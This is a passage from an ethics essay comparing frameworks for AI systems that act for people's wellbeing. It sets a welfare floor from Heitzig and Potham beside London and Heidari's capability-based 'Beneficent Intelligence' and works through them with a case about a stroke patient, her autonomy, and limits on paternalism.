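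The floor would also have to stop applying when Claire refuses resuscitation, since her death would put her below any floor set above zero. As with the simpler designs, this requires a separate rule that makes her decision binding. Heitzig and Potham neither analyse nor test a floor combined with self-assessment.

### A list of basic freedoms

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds on Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach. In its model, the ways of living open to a person depend on their resources, their characteristics and the society they live in. Everyone is entitled to at least one available way of living that meets a minimum level of every basic capability, with Nussbaum's list of ten as the example.

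London and Heidari set two conditions that any permissible action by an AI system must meet. The action must not take away a person's last way of living above the minimums. And for each of the best lives open to the person, as judged by their own considered values, it must leave open one that is at least as good. Replacing the hospital patient's nurse buttons with a heater and an air conditioner would probably fail both. London and Heidari also distinguish meaningful benefits from trivial ones, such as a speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone.

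Under Nussbaum's fixed minimums, Claire might not count as able to have a good life at all. London and Heidari lower a minimum when a profound disability makes it impossible to reach, but not because of poverty or a badly organised society. So Claire would keep her claim to an eye-tracker even if she couldn't afford one. But somebody must still judge what her disability makes impossible, and that changes as equipment improves. A minimum set before speech implants existed could be far too low now.

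The framework also applies to the waiting period. London and Heidari accept paternalism only in rare cases, such as pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train. The person acting must know what the other would choose if well informed, and the other must lack a fact that would change the choice. There must be no way to tell them in time, and the burden of interfering must not outweigh what they stand to lose. Once a new patient has heard about the surveys and understood them, she no longer lacks that fact, so under these conditions the hospital may not make her wait against her will. This is also Savulescu's view.

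London and Heidari don't reduce a life to one number, so their framework can rule actions out but often can't rank the ones that remain. An assistant choosing between a quieter room for Claire and more visits from her brother would have to ask her. They offer the framework as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and say they don't intend anyone to program it into a machine as it stands. They also treat a person's values as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. Claire's stroke may have changed her values, and the framework doesn't settle whether the old or new ones should define her best available life.
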